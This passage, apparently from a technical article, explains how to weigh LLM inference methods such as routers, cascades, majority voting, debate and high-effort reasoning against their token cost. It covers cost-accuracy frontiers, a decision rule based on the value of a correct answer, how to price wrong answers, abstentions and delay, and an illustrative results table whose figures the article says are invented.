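None of the five dominates another, so all of them are on the frontier. But all three routers lie below the line between the two models. Sending a random 85% of the problems to GPT-4.1-mini would cost the same as Si and colleagues' router and score 2.2 points more. On the other two benchmarks, their router beats the mixture, scoring 85.0% against 81.6% on MATH-500 and 94.5% against 92.2% on GSM8K.

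Simhadri's revision pass on HotpotQA narrowly fails. It is on the frontier, but voting on 17% of the questions and making a single run on the rest would use the same number of tokens and score 39.4%, compared with 39.2% for revision. That difference is far smaller than the noise, so the data don't support preferring revision.

For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues draw the leaderboard's frontier as a convex hull, the outer boundary made of such lines, as they did earlier in *AI Agents That Matter*. They start it at zero cost and zero accuracy because using no agent is always an option. Many methods can fall below the hull. *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026), which assigns models to the roles in an agent system, found that only six of the 15 frontier points on HotpotQA were best for some exchange rate between quality and cost. Dropping the other nine caused only a tiny loss.

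Mixing equalises only the averages. A firm that owes every customer the same quality may reasonably prefer a method slightly below the line.

A random mixture also makes no use of the differences between questions. A cascade does, by asking a small model first and passing on only the questions on which it seems unsure. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, show that its error rate is

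error of the random mixture + Cov(D, E_large) − Cov(D, E_small),

where D is 1 if the small model passes the question on and 0 otherwise, and E is 1 if the model named would answer it wrongly. The cascade therefore has fewer errors than the mixture only if passing a question on is more closely associated with the small model's errors than with the large model's. It must also pay for the small model's call on every question. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate alone than a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but it made the better first stage because it judged its own answers better.

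### The decision rule

The earlier test for whether to pay for longer runs applies to any two methods. If a correct answer is worth B more than a wrong one, the more expensive method is worth buying when

B · (A₂ − A₁) > c₂ − c₁.

In other words, the extra cost per extra correct answer has to be less than B. At $1 per million tokens, voting on HotpotQA pays if a correct answer is worth more than 31 cents. On GSM8K, taking Simhadri's figures at face value and leaving out Reflexion, the best method is the single run if a correct answer is worth less than 1 cent, revision if it is worth between 1 and 51 cents, and synthesis if it is worth more.

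Among many methods, the best has the largest B · A − c. A method below a mixing line cannot have the largest value at any B, so the evaluator can discard it before knowing B. METR's note describes a version of this quantity as a score. Under this rule, the score is A − c/B, which is the accuracy a method with c = 0 would need to be equally useful.

The rule assumes that every point of accuracy is worth the same. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, for example if a process can run without supervision only when it never fails. A buyer in that position should set a minimum accuracy and take the cheapest method that meets it.

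Estimating B usually means working out what an error costs. Zellinger and Thomson do this for medical diagnosis. They take an average malpractice payout of $500,000 and assume that two thirds of lawsuits involve a real error, that one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, and that one in 100 is wrong. The expected payout per error is then

$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) ≈ $333.

This covers only what the hospital pays. The harm to patients who never sue would make the figure much higher.

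### Harmful answers and delay

Some methods leave questions unanswered, and then accuracy alone does not determine how many wrong answers reach the user. Let a, w and u be the shares of correct, wrong and missing answers, and let t be the average delay. The best method has the largest

B · a − H · w − S · u − L · t − c,

where B is now the benefit of a correct answer, H the harm from a wrong one, S the cost of a missing one and L the cost of a second's delay. Zellinger and Thomson use almost the same formula, with prices for errors, abstentions and delay. If both methods answer every question equally fast, it reduces to the simple rule with B + H in place of B.

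The retry loop from the earlier example answered 61% of questions correctly and 14% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the other 25%, at a cost of $0.0116 per question. A vote over eight answers cost $0.0304 per question and was right 77% of the time at best, leaving 23% wrong. If a correct answer is worth $1 and a missing answer costs nothing, voting is better as long as a wrong answer does less than about $1.57 of harm. Above that, the loop is better despite its lower accuracy.

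H can also differ between methods that are wrong equally often. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that paid for flights with the wrong credit card, which scores the same as not completing the task. A buyer should read a sample of each method's errors before using the same H for all of them.

The price put on delay can change which model is the better choice. Zellinger and Thomson found that, on hard maths problems and with delay free, reasoning models were worth their higher cost once an error cost more than $0.20 (their abstract gives $0.01). With delay priced at up to $5 a minute, they were generally better only if an error cost more than about $10.

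### A model results table and statement

The table below completes the 200-question example from the discussion of noise. The figures are invented, and the prices are the same $2 and $10 per million tokens used earlier. All four columns show results for the same model.

| | One call | Majority vote | Debate, 3 agents, 2 rounds | One call, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers returned | 64.0% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 77.0% |
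| Difference from voting at the same cost (95% interval) | | | +5.0 (−0.5 to +10.5) | +7.5 (+1.9 to +13.1) |
| At least one final answer correct | 64.0% | 88.0% | 81.0% | 77.0% |
| Missing or unreadable answers | 0.5% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Input tokens | 400 | 4,740 | 9,000 | 400 |
| Output tokens, including hidden reasoning | 300 | 3,550 | 2,700 | 2,000 |
| Cost per question | $0.0038 | $0.0450 | $0.0450 | $0.0208 |
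| Cost multiplier | 1.0 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 5.5 |
| Output tokens written in sequence | 300 | 300 | 900 | 2,000 |
| Answer key used to select or stop | no | no | no | no |

The vote uses 11 or 12 answers per question, to match debate's cost. The high-effort call costs less, so its difference is from a smaller vote that costs $0.0208 and scores 69.5%. A statement to go with the table could read:

> On 200 test questions, a debate among three copies of the model answered 76.0% correctly. A majority vote with the same prompt and the same measured cost, $0.045 per question at list prices of 1 December 2026, answered 71.0% correctly. The 5.0-point difference (95% interval −0.5 to +10.5) does not establish that debate is better. No method used the answer key to select an answer or decide when to stop, and all settings were chosen on 50 separate questions. One call at high reasoning effort scored 77.0%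 for $0.021, so on these figures it is the better buy unless users cannot wait for 2,000 tokens of output.

A real statement would also name the model version and the benchmark. Readers can apply their own values to the figures in the table. Compared with one ordinary call, high effort costs $0.017 more and raises accuracy by 13 points, so it is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than 13 cents. Compared with the vote, high effort is 6 points more accurate and $0.024 cheaper, but it takes 17 seconds longer at 100 tokens per second. If a correct answer is worth $1, the added accuracy and savings are together worth $0.084 per question, or about $18 per hour of extra waiting. A firm whose staff wait for each answer and cost more than that per hour would do better with the vote.

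### If prices keep falling

Tokens get cheaper every year, but this mostly doesn't remove the need to account for cost when comparing methods. If all prices fall tenfold, debate and voting both cost a tenth as much, and the gap in accuracy between them at equal cost stays the same.

Lower prices do change whether a method is worth buying at all. Voting on HotpotQA would then be worthwhile if a correct answer were worth at least 3 cents, instead of 31. Zellinger and Thomson recommend the most powerful available model for most meaningful human work, because errors cost so much more than tokens. If an error costs $100, a few cents per question is irrelevant and there is a reason to buy more accuracy, but the buyer still has to find out which use of the tokens provides it.

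Total spending may not fall either. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites Epoch AI's estimates that average output length grows about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models. It also cites Google's count of tokens processed per month, which rose from 9.7 trillion in 2024 to 3.2 quadrillion in 2026. METR's note quotes research that found that a fixed level of ability becomes much cheaper over time, while the best available performance keeps requiring more spending. Lower prices also don't shorten the wait for a method whose calls have to run one after another.
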